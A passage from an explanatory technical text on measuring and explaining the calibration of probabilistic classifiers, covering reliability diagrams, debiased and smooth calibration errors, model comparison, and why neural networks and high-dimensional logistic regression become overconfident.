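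These simulations treat the test cases as independent. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, show that this can make the bars too short for wind power forecasts, because successive hours resemble each other. The neighbouring pixels that Viti and Holler study also resemble each other. A million pixels from 50 scans contain much less information than a million separate scans, so the number of cases can overstate how much information the test set contains. One remedy is to resample whole scans, patients or days instead of single predictions.

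### Diagrams without fixed bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression to choose the bins from the data. This method assumes that the true frequency of an event never falls as its predicted probability rises. The algorithm sorts the cases by predicted probability and starts with each case as its own group, whose average is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. It then merges neighboring groups wherever the first has a higher average than the second, until the averages never decrease.

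Flach's eight rain forecasts, which looked perfect in two bins and flawed in four, show how this works. Sorted by forecast, the outcomes were 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Only the fourth and fifth are out of order, so the algorithm merges them into a group with an average of 0.5. The fitted curve is 0 for forecasts up to 0.3, 0.5 for forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6, and 1 for forecasts of 0.7 or more. The algorithm chooses the bins itself, but eight cases are still far too few to judge the forecaster.

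The method gave more informative results on real forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from a European weather model that is run 52 times with slight variations. The fitted frequency of rain was 12.5% when 9 to 20 of the 52 runs (17% to 38%) predicted rain, and 48.1% when 21 to 42 runs (40% to 81%) did. Long flat stretches like these mean the forecasts distinguish poorly between the cases within them.

A consistency band around the diagonal shows where the curve of a calibrated model would probably lie, and a confidence band around the fitted curve shows where the true curve probably lies. When almost every prediction has a different value, the error of the fitted curve shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes eight times as much data. When the predictions take only a few fixed values, halving the error takes four times as much data.

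*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) replaces the bins with a moving average. At each point on the confidence scale, the curve is an average of all the outcomes, weighted by a bell curve centered on that point. Unlike an isotonic fit, the curve can go down, so it can show where higher confidence goes with lower accuracy.

To calculate the smooth ECE, they average the differences between outcome and confidence in the same way, take the absolute value at each point, and add up the results, giving more weight to regions with more predictions. A wider bell curve smooths away more of the error, so the result depends on the width. They choose the one width that equals the resulting smooth ECE. If a width of 0.02 gives an error of 0.06 and a width of 0.08 gives 0.03, the right width lies in between, and a computer finds it by repeatedly halving the interval.

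This removes the jumps that occur when a prediction crosses from one bin to another, but sampling noise remains, so a calibrated model still scores above zero on a finite test set. Błasiok and Nakkiran's software therefore adds uncertainty intervals. They also recommend ordinary bins for forecasters who use only a few values, such as multiples of 10%.

### Subtracting the noise

Kumar and colleagues study an estimator from meteorology that removes most of the inflation. It works with squared gaps, because their average inflation is easy to calculate. The expected squared gap in a bin is the true squared gap plus the variance of the noise, so the estimator subtracts an estimate of that variance:

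debiased squared error = Σ (n_m / n) × [ (acc(m) − conf(m))² − acc(m)(1 − acc(m)) / (n_m − 1) ]

For the constructed linear model, the squared gaps average 0.0001 and the correction is 0.0009. Subtracting the correction gives a slightly negative number, so the data contain no evidence of miscalibration. For the network, the squared gaps average 0.019 and the correction is about 0.001. In square-root terms, the correction lowers the network's error only from 13.8 to 13.4 points.

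Kumar and colleagues prove that, with their correction, the number of cases needed for a given relative precision grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of the number of bins. They tested the correction on CIFAR-10 by treating the error on 7,000 photographs as the true value and estimating it from smaller samples. The corrected estimates were much closer to the true value than the uncorrected ones, especially with small samples or many bins. They also offer a correction for the ordinary ECE but give no proof for it. Neither correction can recover errors that cancel inside a bin.

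### Problems with many classes

A top-class diagram can look perfect while the individual class probabilities are wrong, however many test cases there are. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an example with three classes in which a model makes only two different predictions, equally often:

| Class | First prediction | True probability | Second prediction | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
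| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The model's confidence is always 0.6. It is right 70% of the time when it makes the first prediction and 50% of the time when it makes the second. Overall it is right 60% of the time, so the only dot on its reliability diagram lies on the diagonal. However, class 3 occurs in 20% of the cases where the model gives it zero probability.

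A separate two-class diagram for each class would show this. Kumar and colleagues combine the errors from such diagrams into one number, giving larger weights to more important classes. But these diagrams need more data. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test photographs per class, so each diagram has very few cases at high predicted probabilities. An analyst can instead check a few important classes or merge related ones.

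Even class-by-class diagrams can miss errors in how the probabilities combine. In another example by Vaicenavicius and colleagues, a model predicts 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 when the true probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Its other predictions err in the opposite direction, so every class looks calibrated. The researchers draw all the errors for three classes as arrows inside a triangle, but such plots are possible only for up to four classes.

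### Comparing two models

Ranking two models by their raw ECEs is unreliable because noise inflates the two by different amounts. Vaicenavicius and colleagues found that two newer networks could have lower ECEs than LeNet on CIFAR-10, although LeNet's diagram was more consistent with calibration. A fairer comparison on the same test set could go like this:

1. Before looking at the results, choose one calibration measure and use it for both models. The debiased error with equal-count bins of at least 250 cases is a reasonable choice.
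2. Draw both reliability diagrams with consistency bars, and put the histograms beneath them. Add separate diagrams for any classes where mistakes would be costly.
3. Report accuracy and log loss beside the calibration error, since a model can be calibrated without distinguishing between cases.
4. Measure the uncertainty of the difference by paired resampling. Draw test cases at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keep both models' predictions for each case drawn, and recompute the difference between the models. Repeat this 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the 1,000 differences is the standard error of the original one.

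For step 3, it also helps to know why two overall scores differ. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* splits the average squared error of rain forecasts for Niamey into parts. The error was 0.266 for the European weather model and 0.206 for a simple statistical model. The European model's worse calibration accounted for about 0.05 of the difference, and its weaker ability to tell wet days from dry ones accounted for about 0.01.

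Pairing reduces the standard error in step 4 because both models tend to fail on the same hard cases, and those shared failures cancel in the difference. The constructed network is 5.1 points more accurate than the linear model. If the two had been tested on separate sets of 1,000 cases, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.9 points. If they are tested on the same 1,000 cases, and only the network is right in 131 of them and only the linear model in 80, the standard error falls to 1.4 points.

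Resampling repeats some cases, which adds noise and inflates the resampled calibration errors. The original difference in calibration error, plus or minus two standard errors, is therefore a better guide than the average of the resampled differences. If that interval includes zero, the test set is too small to determine which model is better calibrated.

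## Why does a flexible model trained on finite data become overconfident?

A flexible model fits chance patterns in its training labels along with the real pattern. Its confidence then reflects both, although the chance patterns won't recur in new cases. This tends to push the dots of a reliability diagram below the diagonal, whereas chance variation in the test set scatters them to both sides.

### A lookup table with three labels per cell

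Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of input, or cells, and the true probability of label 1 is 0.7 in every cell. The training set has three labelled examples from each cell. The most flexible model possible is a lookup table with a separate adjustable value for each cell. Minimising log loss sets each value to the share of 1s among that cell's three labels, because the loss on those labels is lowest at their observed frequency.

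| 1s among the three labels | Share of cells | Prediction | Confidence | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 44.1% | 1 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 18.9% | 0 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 2.7% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| All | 100% | | 0.79 | 0.61 |

In 37% of the cells, the lookup table has a confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 67%. In the other 63% of cells, its confidence is 67% and its accuracy is 58%. Overall, its confidence averages 79% and its accuracy 61%, so its ECE is 17.6 points.

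The model uses the same three labels to choose which class to predict and to set its confidence in that prediction. If a class is overrepresented among them by chance, the model is more likely to predict it, and the same excess inflates the model's confidence.

None of this is visible in the training data. On the training labels, the lookup table is right 79% of the time, which matches its confidence exactly. Its training log loss is about 0.40, compared with about 0.61 for the true probabilities, so someone who chose between them by training loss would pick the lookup table. On new cases, the lookup table's log loss is infinite because it gives a probability of 0 to labels that occur.

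A model with a single parameter shared by all the cells outputs the fraction of 1s among all 300 labels. This fraction has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the output is about 0.70. The model always predicts 1 and is right 70% of the time.

More data helps the lookup table too. With 30 labels per cell, its average confidence is 70.1% and its accuracy is 69.5%, so the gap shrinks from 17.6 points to about 0.6. But the outputs of individual cells still vary by chance. Some are 0.8 and others 0.6, when all should be 0.7, so the reliability diagram would show underconfidence on the left and overconfidence on the right, with an ECE of about 6 points.

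With one label per cell, the lookup table has confidence 1 in every cell and is right 58% of the time. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) analyses this limit for networks that memorise a single noisy label for each input. These networks have confidence 1 on every input, so their ECE equals their error rate, which would be 42 points here.

The shared parameter did well because the cells were alike. If the true probability were instead 0.9 in 75 cells and 0.1 in the other 25, the average would still be 0.7, so the shared model would still output about 0.70, predict 1 everywhere and be right 70% of the time. The lookup table with three labels per cell would have an average confidence of 91% and an accuracy of 88%. It would be overconfident by about 3 points, but most people would probably still prefer it because it would be 18 points more accurate than the shared model.

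The lookup table is also overconfident when it has few samples. After three 1s in a row, it gives 1 a probability of 100%, but three 1s would occur 34% of the time if the true probability were 0.7, and 12.5% of the time if it were 0.5. If every true probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, averaging over them after seeing three 1s gives 0.8. Bayesian neural networks apply the same idea by using a range of plausible values for each weight. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) shows reliability diagrams in which such a network is better calibrated than an ordinary one.

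### Growing weights

In cells with mixed labels, the lookup table's confidence stops at 0.67. A network trained on photographs rarely receives the same input twice, so it has no mixed cells to limit its confidence. If it can classify every training example correctly, it can always lower its training log loss further by becoming more confident.

If a two-class linear model gives a training example a logit of 1 in favour of the correct class, its confidence is 0.73 and its loss is 0.313. Multiplying all the weights by 5 raises the logit to 5 and the confidence to 0.993, and reduces the loss to 0.0067. The predicted class and the boundary between the classes stay the same. But for a new example with a logit of 1 in favour of the wrong class, the same multiplication raises the loss from 1.31 to 5.01.

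Training errors would stop this growth. Suppose ten training examples all have a logit of 1 for the predicted class, and nine of the predictions are right. If a factor c multiplies every logit, the average loss is

0.9 × ln(1 + e^−c) + 0.1 × ln(1 + e^c)

The loss is lowest at c = ln 9, or about 2.2, where the confidence is 0.9, the same as the training accuracy. The one misclassified example keeps the model from becoming more confident on the other nine. If the model becomes flexible enough to fit that example too, the second term disappears and the loss keeps falling however large c becomes.

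Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how this growth proceeds in linear models. Their theorem covers separable data, meaning that some flat boundary puts every training example on its correct side, and gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. After t steps the weights are

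w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ points in the direction that gives the boundary with the largest margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training examples. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the weight vector's direction converges while its length grows without limit. For the nearest training examples, the logit grows like log t, so the odds in favour of the correct class grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

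The weights grow slowly, only about doubling between a thousand steps and a million, but they never stop growing. Soudry and colleagues also prove that if the largest-margin boundary misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually rises at least as fast as log t.

The same pattern appeared in a convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, trained on CIFAR-10 with no penalty on large weights. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The second column gives the overall size of the weights in the last layer.

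| Epoch | Weight size | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.9% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell by over a quarter. If nearly all of the final loss came from the 8.9% of examples the model got wrong, each would have a loss of about 13, meaning the model assigned the true class a probability of around two in a million. Soudry and colleagues conclude that the rising loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse, and they recommend watching the validation error when deciding how long to train. This is reasonable when only the labels are needed, but it is bad advice for anyone who will act on the probabilities.

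Their proof applies to deep networks only in special cases, for example when training changes a single layer and the pattern of active units no longer changes. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the logits by a fixed power of that constant. In a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies the logits by eight, so modestly larger weights can have a large effect on confidence.

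Larger margins always raise confidence while the prediction stays the same, but they worsen calibration only if accuracy doesn't keep up with confidence, as *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out for fine-tuning and data selection. If a network were right about every new case, more confidence would improve its calibration. Growing margins harm calibration because the training error can reach zero when the error on new cases can't.

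Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied logistic regression with at least as many input features as training examples, and with noisy labels that no boundary could predict perfectly. Such a model can still separate its training data. They proved that if gradient descent runs forever, the log loss on new data goes to infinity, and the average squared distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones stays above a positive constant.

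With the right stopping time, the same procedure approaches the true probabilities as the training set grows. The proof uses the true weights to set that time. These are unknown in practice, so the proof shows that a good stopping time exists but not how to find it. In their simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 inputs, both the log loss and the error rate on new data got worse once the model fitted all its training labels. In contrast, the error of Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept falling. Long training always makes the probabilities more extreme in this setting, but its effect on accuracy depends on the data.

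### The experiments of 2017

Guo and colleagues also varied one factor at a time to find out which differences between LeNet and the 110-layer ResNet mattered. Using ResNets on CIFAR-100, they first varied the depth with 64 filters, or pattern detectors, in each layer, then varied the number of filters with the depth fixed at 14 layers. The ECE grew substantially with both depth and the number of filters, although even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

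Next they tested batch normalization, a technique that keeps the values inside a network in a steady range during training. It slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer convolutional network but made its calibration worse, whatever learning rate they used. (The learning rate sets the size of each training step.)

The fourth factor was weight decay, which penalises large weights and so opposes the growth described above. In a 110-layer ResNet, more weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best. People who tuned weight decay for accuracy alone would therefore have used too little for good calibration. By 2015, the best networks for ImageNet used at most a tenth as much weight decay as those of earlier years.

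Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality". Changing one factor at a time does show that the factor mattered in that network, but not how it mattered. For example, batch normalization speeds up training, so it may simply bring a network sooner to the stage where its weights grow.

Guo and colleagues' most informative plot tracks a 110-layer ResNet during training on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, a method that randomly skips layers during training. At epoch 250 they cut the learning rate to a tenth, and both the test error and the test log loss dropped at once. After that, the test log loss rose while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting, which made its probabilities worse but not its classifications. Guo and colleagues give the same explanation as for depth and width: once a network classifies almost all of its training examples correctly,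 it can still reduce the training loss by raising its confidence.

### The calibration generalization gap

If overconfidence comes from the difference between training data and new data, it should be possible to measure it that way. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, start from an inequality that holds for any model:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

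The last term is the calibration gap. The inequality is trivial, but they add two substantive claims from experiments. First, the training ECE is usually close to zero for networks trained with log loss, even when the networks still make many training errors. Second, the calibration gap is usually no larger than the ordinary generalization gap, |test error − training error|. Together, these claims imply that a network with about the same error rate on new data as on its training data should be well calibrated.

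To test this, they needed far more pictures than CIFAR-10 has, so they used the cars and trucks from CIFAR-5m, a set of about six million artificial pictures from an image generator trained on CIFAR-10. A large classifier had labeled the pictures, so identical pictures should always have the same label. Label noise therefore isn't needed to explain the overconfidence in this experiment. A network can become overconfident just by fitting 10,000 pictures without fully learning what separates cars from trucks.

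The main comparison used two copies of a small Vision Transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. One copy was trained on 10,000 pictures, repeated a hundred times, and the other on a million different pictures, used once each. Both processed a million pictures in total, counting repeats, so only the repetition differed.

For roughly the first 1,000 training steps, the copy trained on repeated pictures had an ECE below 5 points on both training and test data, even though its test error was initially above 20%. By step 992, most of its predictions had a confidence of 0.9 or higher, and it was becoming overconfident. At step 4,032, its training error and training ECE were close to zero, and its test ECE was close to its test error. The test ECE of the copy trained on fresh pictures stayed at or below about 5 points throughout.

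This is better evidence about causes than the depth and width experiments, because the two networks were the same size. A large network becomes overconfident when it can fit a training set that is too small to determine the right answer for new cases, not merely because it is large.

Carrell and colleagues also trained eight networks on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 pictures. Across these networks, test ECE rose almost linearly with test error. They repeated the main experiment with six families of networks, from the older AlexNet to Vision Transformers, and the calibration gap stayed below the generalization gap throughout training. A version with all ten classes and 25,000 training pictures gave similar results.

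We can expect the second claim to hold for overconfident networks. If a network is calibrated on its training data, its average confidence there equals its training accuracy. If it is overconfident in every bin on new data, its test ECE is its average confidence on that data minus its test accuracy. So if it is also no more confident on new data than on the training data, its test ECE can't exceed its training accuracy minus its test accuracy, which is the generalization gap. The lookup table with three labels per cell reaches this limit. Its training ECE is zero, its error is 21% on the training labels and 38.6% on new ones, and its test ECE and generalization gap are both 17.6 points.

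The same example shows how the claim can fail. With 30 labels per cell, the lookup table's generalization gap is only about half a point, but its test ECE is about 6 points. Overconfidence in some cells and underconfidence in others barely affect the error rate, but both count towards the ECE.

Carrell and colleagues write that neither claim is universally true and that they can't yet define the settings in which the claims hold. They trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of adding altered copies of the training images, because they wanted networks that easily fit their training sets. They note that the test ECE of such a network approaches its test error as training continues indefinitely.

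### When does minimising the loss give calibration?

Log loss is a proper loss, so its expected value is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities. No real model reaches the true probabilities, so this alone can't explain why some networks are calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a weaker condition that is enough for calibration.

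A finished model's outputs can be adjusted with a fixed rule, such as "whenever the model outputs 0.9, use 0.8 instead". This rule lowers the expected loss if events with an output of 0.9 happen 80% of the time, but if they happen 90% of the time, no replacement for 0.9 can lower it. A model is therefore perfectly calibrated if and only if no such rule would reduce its expected loss. Even the base-rate predictor, which ignores its input, is perfectly calibrated.

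Networks can't compute every conceivable rule, so Błasiok and colleagues restrict attention to smooth ones, which don't treat 0.90 and 0.91 very differently. They measure calibration in a matching way. Let p be the predicted probability of label 1, and choose a function h(p) with values between −1 and 1 that never changes faster than p does. The smooth calibration error, which differs from the moving-average measure of Błasiok and Nakkiran, is the largest value that any such h can give to the average of

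h(p) × (label − p)

If s is this error and G is the most by which a smooth rule could lower the expected squared error, the theorem is

s² ≤ G ≤ 2s

For example, if no smooth rule can lower the squared error by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar pair of bounds holds for log loss when the rules adjust the logits.

For the lookup table with three labels per cell, replacing every output with 0.7 would lower the expected squared error on new cases from 0.28 to 0.21, so G is 0.07. On the training labels, the outputs already equal the observed frequencies, so no rule can improve them and the model meets the condition.

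Błasiok and colleagues explain the history of neural networks in these terms. A network can often absorb a smooth adjustment of its outputs by adding a few layers, so good training should leave little to gain from one. But training works on the training loss, and calibration depends on the loss for new data. The image classifiers of around 2017 fitted small datasets completely, which made the two very different. Newer models train on such large datasets that the two nearly coincide, and *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) even finds recent image models underconfident on data like their training data. The theorem supports this account but doesn't prove it, since it assumes that training minimises the loss over the whole population. (Logistic regression can't absorb most such adjustments, so it can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data.)

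Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, extend the theory to finite training sets by proving a counterpart to the decomposition of Carrell and colleagues for two-class problems. With high probability, the smooth calibration error on new data is at most the error on the training data plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows and increases with the complexity of the family of models. One of their measures of complexity is how well the family can match random labels. A network that reproduces over 99% of random labels scores about as high as possible on this measure, so the bound permits almost any amount of miscalibration. The bound is therefore useful for restricted models but doesn't explain why some very flexible models are well calibrated.

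One way to restrict a model is to penalize large weights, as weight decay does. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) shows that, under its assumptions, a fully trained model with a penalty of strength λ has a smooth calibration error of at most √λ on its training data. A smaller λ lowers this bound but allows a more complex model, which widens the gap between calibration error on training data and on new data, so an intermediate λ is best. This is consistent with the weight-decay experiment of Guo and colleagues, but the paper's concrete guarantees are for kernel methods, which predict from similarity to the training examples, and not for deep networks such as a 110-layer ResNet. The stronger guarantee also requires one-dimensional inputs.

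Another route is to make training insensitive to any single example. Changing one label moves a cell's output in the three-label lookup table by 0.33, but moves the shared parameter by only 0.003. *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that if replacing one training example hardly changes the distribution of models that training can produce, then the model must behave similarly, on average, on training data and new data. The paper extends this result to calibration.

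Differential privacy, a standard for hiding whether a given person's data were in the training set, provides such stability. Smaller values of its parameter ε give more privacy. By the paper's formula, ignoring a second privacy parameter that is usually tiny, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can differ between training and new data by at most 0.05 when ε = 0.1, but by up to 0.46 when ε = 1. The guarantee is therefore useful only under very strict privacy, which usually reduces accuracy. It also ensures only that the averages on training and new data are similar, so a model that is badly calibrated on its training data can remain badly calibrated on new data.

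### Curvature and margins

Most of these studies examine a model after training or compare a few points during it. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tracked the ECE and sharpness, a measure of how strongly the loss curves upwards when the weights change, throughout training. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, using five optimizers (procedures for updating the weights).

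On the training data, ECE and sharpness rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.63 to 0.92 depending on the optimizer. On the test data, the average correlation was at least 0.96 for three of the optimizers, but only 0.15 for the widely used AdamW and −0.10 for Muon, a newer optimizer.

Morosini and colleagues trace the link to a common cause. Define an example's margin m as the logit of its true class minus the highest other logit, so that m is negative if the prediction is wrong. Let Q be the average of e^−m over the examples. When a model with K classes gets every training example right, its training ECE satisfies

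Q / K ≤ ECE ≤ (K − 1) × Q

The sharpness is also at most a constant times Q if small changes in the weights have a limited effect on the logits. As the margins grow, Q shrinks, so both quantities fall towards zero. This is the same weight growth that Soudry and colleagues described, and on the training data it looks like an improvement in calibration.

Q behaves very differently on new data, because wrong predictions have negative margins, which become more negative as the weights grow. A looser upper bound, which uses the smallest margin within a small neighbourhood of each input, still holds there, but it quickly becomes useless. Among 1,000 two-class test cases, a single mistake with a margin of −7 raises Q above 1, which ECE can never exceed. The theory is therefore much less informative about the test set than about the training set, where overconfidence is not the problem.

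Models trained with the Muon optimizer had unusually large training margins and a training ECE near zero, but their test ECE stayed high.

The experimental results are mixed on whether sharpness itself matters. SAM, an optimizer that favors regions where the loss is flat, had a training ECE much like that of ordinary training, whereas Muon's was lower. Morosini and colleagues conclude from this that avoiding steep directions during training improves calibration on the training data more than ending up in a flat region does. But in a separate test with a 20-layer ResNet under standard training, SAM had by far the lowest test ECE, at 2.0 points, compared with 6.1 for AdamW, 6.5 for Muon and 8.1 for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. SAM was also the most accurate of the four, so its advantage may come from a smaller generalization gap.

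They also changed the training objective to keep margins large when the input image is slightly altered. This cut Muon's test ECE from 6.5 to 1.9 points and slightly raised its accuracy, which suggests that margins are at least part of the cause. All of these experiments used small image classifiers, and Morosini and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for language models.

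## Is a linear model protected from overconfidence?

A linear model with hundreds of training cases per feature (input) is often close to calibrated if its assumptions fit the data. This protection comes mainly from the high ratio of cases to features. As the ratio falls, the protection weakens much sooner than the traditional rules of thumb imply.

### What fitting guarantees

Let zᵢ be the logit that logistic regression gives training case i, pᵢ the corresponding probability and yᵢ the label, which is 1 or 0. The log loss over all the training cases is

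Σ [ ln(1 + e^zᵢ) − yᵢzᵢ ]

Raising zᵢ slightly changes this loss at a rate of pᵢ − yᵢ. At the minimum, no small change to any weight can lower the loss, so for every feature j

Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢⱼ = 0

The intercept, the constant in the logit, acts as the weight of a feature that always equals 1, so its condition is Σ pᵢ = Σ yᵢ. The mean predicted probability therefore equals the observed rate on the training data. If 300 of 1,000 training patients are ill, the average predicted risk is exactly 30%. The same holds within any group that has its own yes-or-no feature. If smoking is such a feature, the average predicted risk among smokers equals their observed rate.

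Multiplying each condition by its weight and adding gives Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) zᵢ = 0. Scaling all the logits by the same factor therefore can't lower the training loss, so the calibration slope on the training data is exactly 1.

These guarantees cover only the training data, and they usually hold for neural networks too. The last layer of a typical classification network is a softmax regression with intercepts, so it meets the same conditions at any minimum of the training loss. Even the overconfident lookup table with three labels per cell was perfectly calibrated on its training labels.

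A linear model with few features has little room to fit noise, which helps protect it from overconfidence. With 10 features and 10,000 training cases, it has only 11 numbers to adjust, and each averages over the noise in thousands of labels. Adding features reduces this protection. Once the number of features exceeds about half the number of training cases, the model can typically fit even random labels perfectly.

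### Overconfidence in a correct model

A linear model is already somewhat overconfident well before that point. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, for a setting that should favour the linear model. The n training examples have d features drawn from a normal distribution, and their labels follow a logistic model. The model only has to learn the weights, which it does by minimising log loss without any penalty.

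They let n and d grow together at a fixed ratio d/n. If the ratio is small enough, the fitted model is overconfident at every level between 0.5 and 1, and the excess is approximately

stated probability − true probability ≈ C × d/n

where C is a positive number that depends on the stated probability and on how strongly the features predict the label. By symmetry, stated probabilities below 0.5 are too low.

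If the true logits have a standard deviation of 1, most of the true probabilities lie between 0.12 and 0.88, and the limiting formula in the proof gives C ≈ 1.34 at a stated probability of 0.90. That stated probability is too high by about 0.1 percentage points with 1,000 training cases per feature, 1.3 points with 100, and 6 or 7 points with 20.

This result is consistent with textbook theory, which holds the number of features fixed while the number of cases grows, and predicts that the error at a given level is about equally likely to be positive or negative. Random variation in the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the bias towards overconfidence is proportional to d/n, so with d fixed the bias shrinks faster. With 10,000 cases in the example above, random variation moves the error at 0.90 by about half a point in either direction. The bias is only 0.1 points with ten features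 but 1.3 points with a hundred. It exceeds the random variation when the number of features is larger than roughly the square root of the number of cases.

### Length and direction

The d weights can be pictured as an arrow in d dimensions. The direction of the arrow determines which combination of features the model uses, and its length determines how extreme the logits are. Let L be the length of the true weights, L̂ the length of the fitted weights and θ the angle between them. When the model states a probability of p, the true probability is the average, over a standard normal random number Z, of

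σ( (L cos θ / L̂) × logit(p) + L sin θ × Z )

where logit(p) is the log-odds of p, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability.

Suppose the true length is 1, the fitted length is 1.2 and the cosine of the angle is 0.9. For a stated probability of 0.90:

1. The log-odds of 0.90 are 2.20.
2. Multiplying by 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 gives 1.65, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84.
3. The sine of the angle is 0.44, so the true log-odds of these cases are spread around 1.65 with a standard deviation of 0.44. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.83.

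The average in step 3 is lower than 0.84 because σ flattens as it approaches 1. A case with log-odds above 1.65 raises the average less than a case the same distance below 1.65 lowers it.

Either fault alone would make the model overconfident. Predictions made with 0.90 confidence would be correct 86% of the time if the weights had the true direction but a length of 1.2, and 87% of the time if they had the true length but a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction. A model whose direction is slightly wrong is therefore calibrated only if its weights are shorter than the true ones. Here a length of about 0.87 would calibrate the model, but minimising log loss on the training data produced 1.2.

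Under Bai and colleagues' approximations for small ratios, a fit like this is typical when d/n is 0.05 to 0.06, or 17 to 20 cases per feature. Few of its predictions are extreme, but its average confidence of about 70% is still about 4.5 percentage points above its accuracy.

Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, use the same geometry to correct the predicted probabilities. They rescale the fitted weights, add random noise to the logit and average the resulting probabilities, using more noise when the angle is larger. The angle depends on the unknown true weights, but they show how to estimate it reliably from the training data if the correlations between the features are known. They prove that the corrected probabilities are calibrated in the limit where n and d grow together. In the example, the correction is nearly the same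 as multiplying every logit by 0.72.

### How large the inflation can be

The proof by Bai and colleagues builds on *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, in which Sur and Candès (2018) worked out how far the fitted weights stray from the true ones. Sur and Candès used 4,000 cases and 800 features in their main simulations, or 0.2 features per case. The true logits had a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the features predicted the labels well.

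The fitted weights were centred on about 1.5 times the true weights. Multiplying log-odds by 1.5 turns a probability of 0.80 into 0.89. The weights also varied more between datasets than textbook theory predicts. For features with no real effect, the standard deviation of the fitted weight was about 4.75, against a predicted 2.66. This extra variation turns the fitted weight vector away from the true direction.

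Putting both figures into the formula above shows that when this model predicts a probability of 0.90, the true probability is only about 0.70, and when it predicts 0.99, the true probability is about 0.85. The model is this overconfident even though it is linear, its form is exactly right, and it has five training cases for every feature.

Correlation between features doesn't remove the problem. Zhao, Sur and Candès (2022), in *The asymptotic distribution of the MLE in high-dimensional logistic models*, extended the theory to normally distributed features with any pattern of correlation and found that fitting still inflates all the weights by a common factor. This makes sense because, without a penalty, replacing the d features with d linearly independent weighted sums of them leaves every fitted probability unchanged.

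### Simulations and photographs

Bai and colleagues checked their theorem on simulated data with 100 features and a true weight vector of length 1. They used 10,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 400 training cases, so the ratio of features to cases ranged from 0.01 to 0.25, and they fitted models to five datasets of each size. Because they knew the true weights, they could calculate the calibration curves from the formula, without the noise of a test set. The models were overconfident at all four ratios, and more so as the ratio rose. The average curves almost coincided with the theoretical ones, although the theory is for the limit of infinitely many features.

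Real photographs violate the assumptions, because pixel values aren't normally distributed and a linear model can't capture what distinguishes a picture of a cat. Bai and colleagues therefore also trained a softmax regression on the first five classes of CIFAR-10. They used 25,000 training pictures with 3,072 pixel values each, so the ratio of pixel values to training pictures was 0.12. They left out the intercept because the classes were equally common. On 5,000 test pictures the model was overconfident, especially in the highest-confidence bins.

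This result could be due to the number of features or to a linear model having the wrong form for photographs. To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced every label with a random one drawn from the fitted model's own probabilities, which made softmax regression exactly the right model. A new softmax regression trained on these labels was even more overconfident than the one trained on the real labels, so the wrong form can't be the whole explanation. A repeat with all ten classes gave similar results.

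### An exception

Bai and colleagues also studied models that replace σ with another curve and adapt the loss to match, and these models need not be overconfident. If the curve bends downwards everywhere above 0.5, as σ does, the model is overconfident at every level above 0.5 when d/n is small. If part of the curve bends upwards, the averaging in step 3 raises the true probability there, which works against overconfidence.

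They constructed such a curve. For logits between −2π and 2π, it gives a logit z the probability

1/2 + (z − sin z) / 4π

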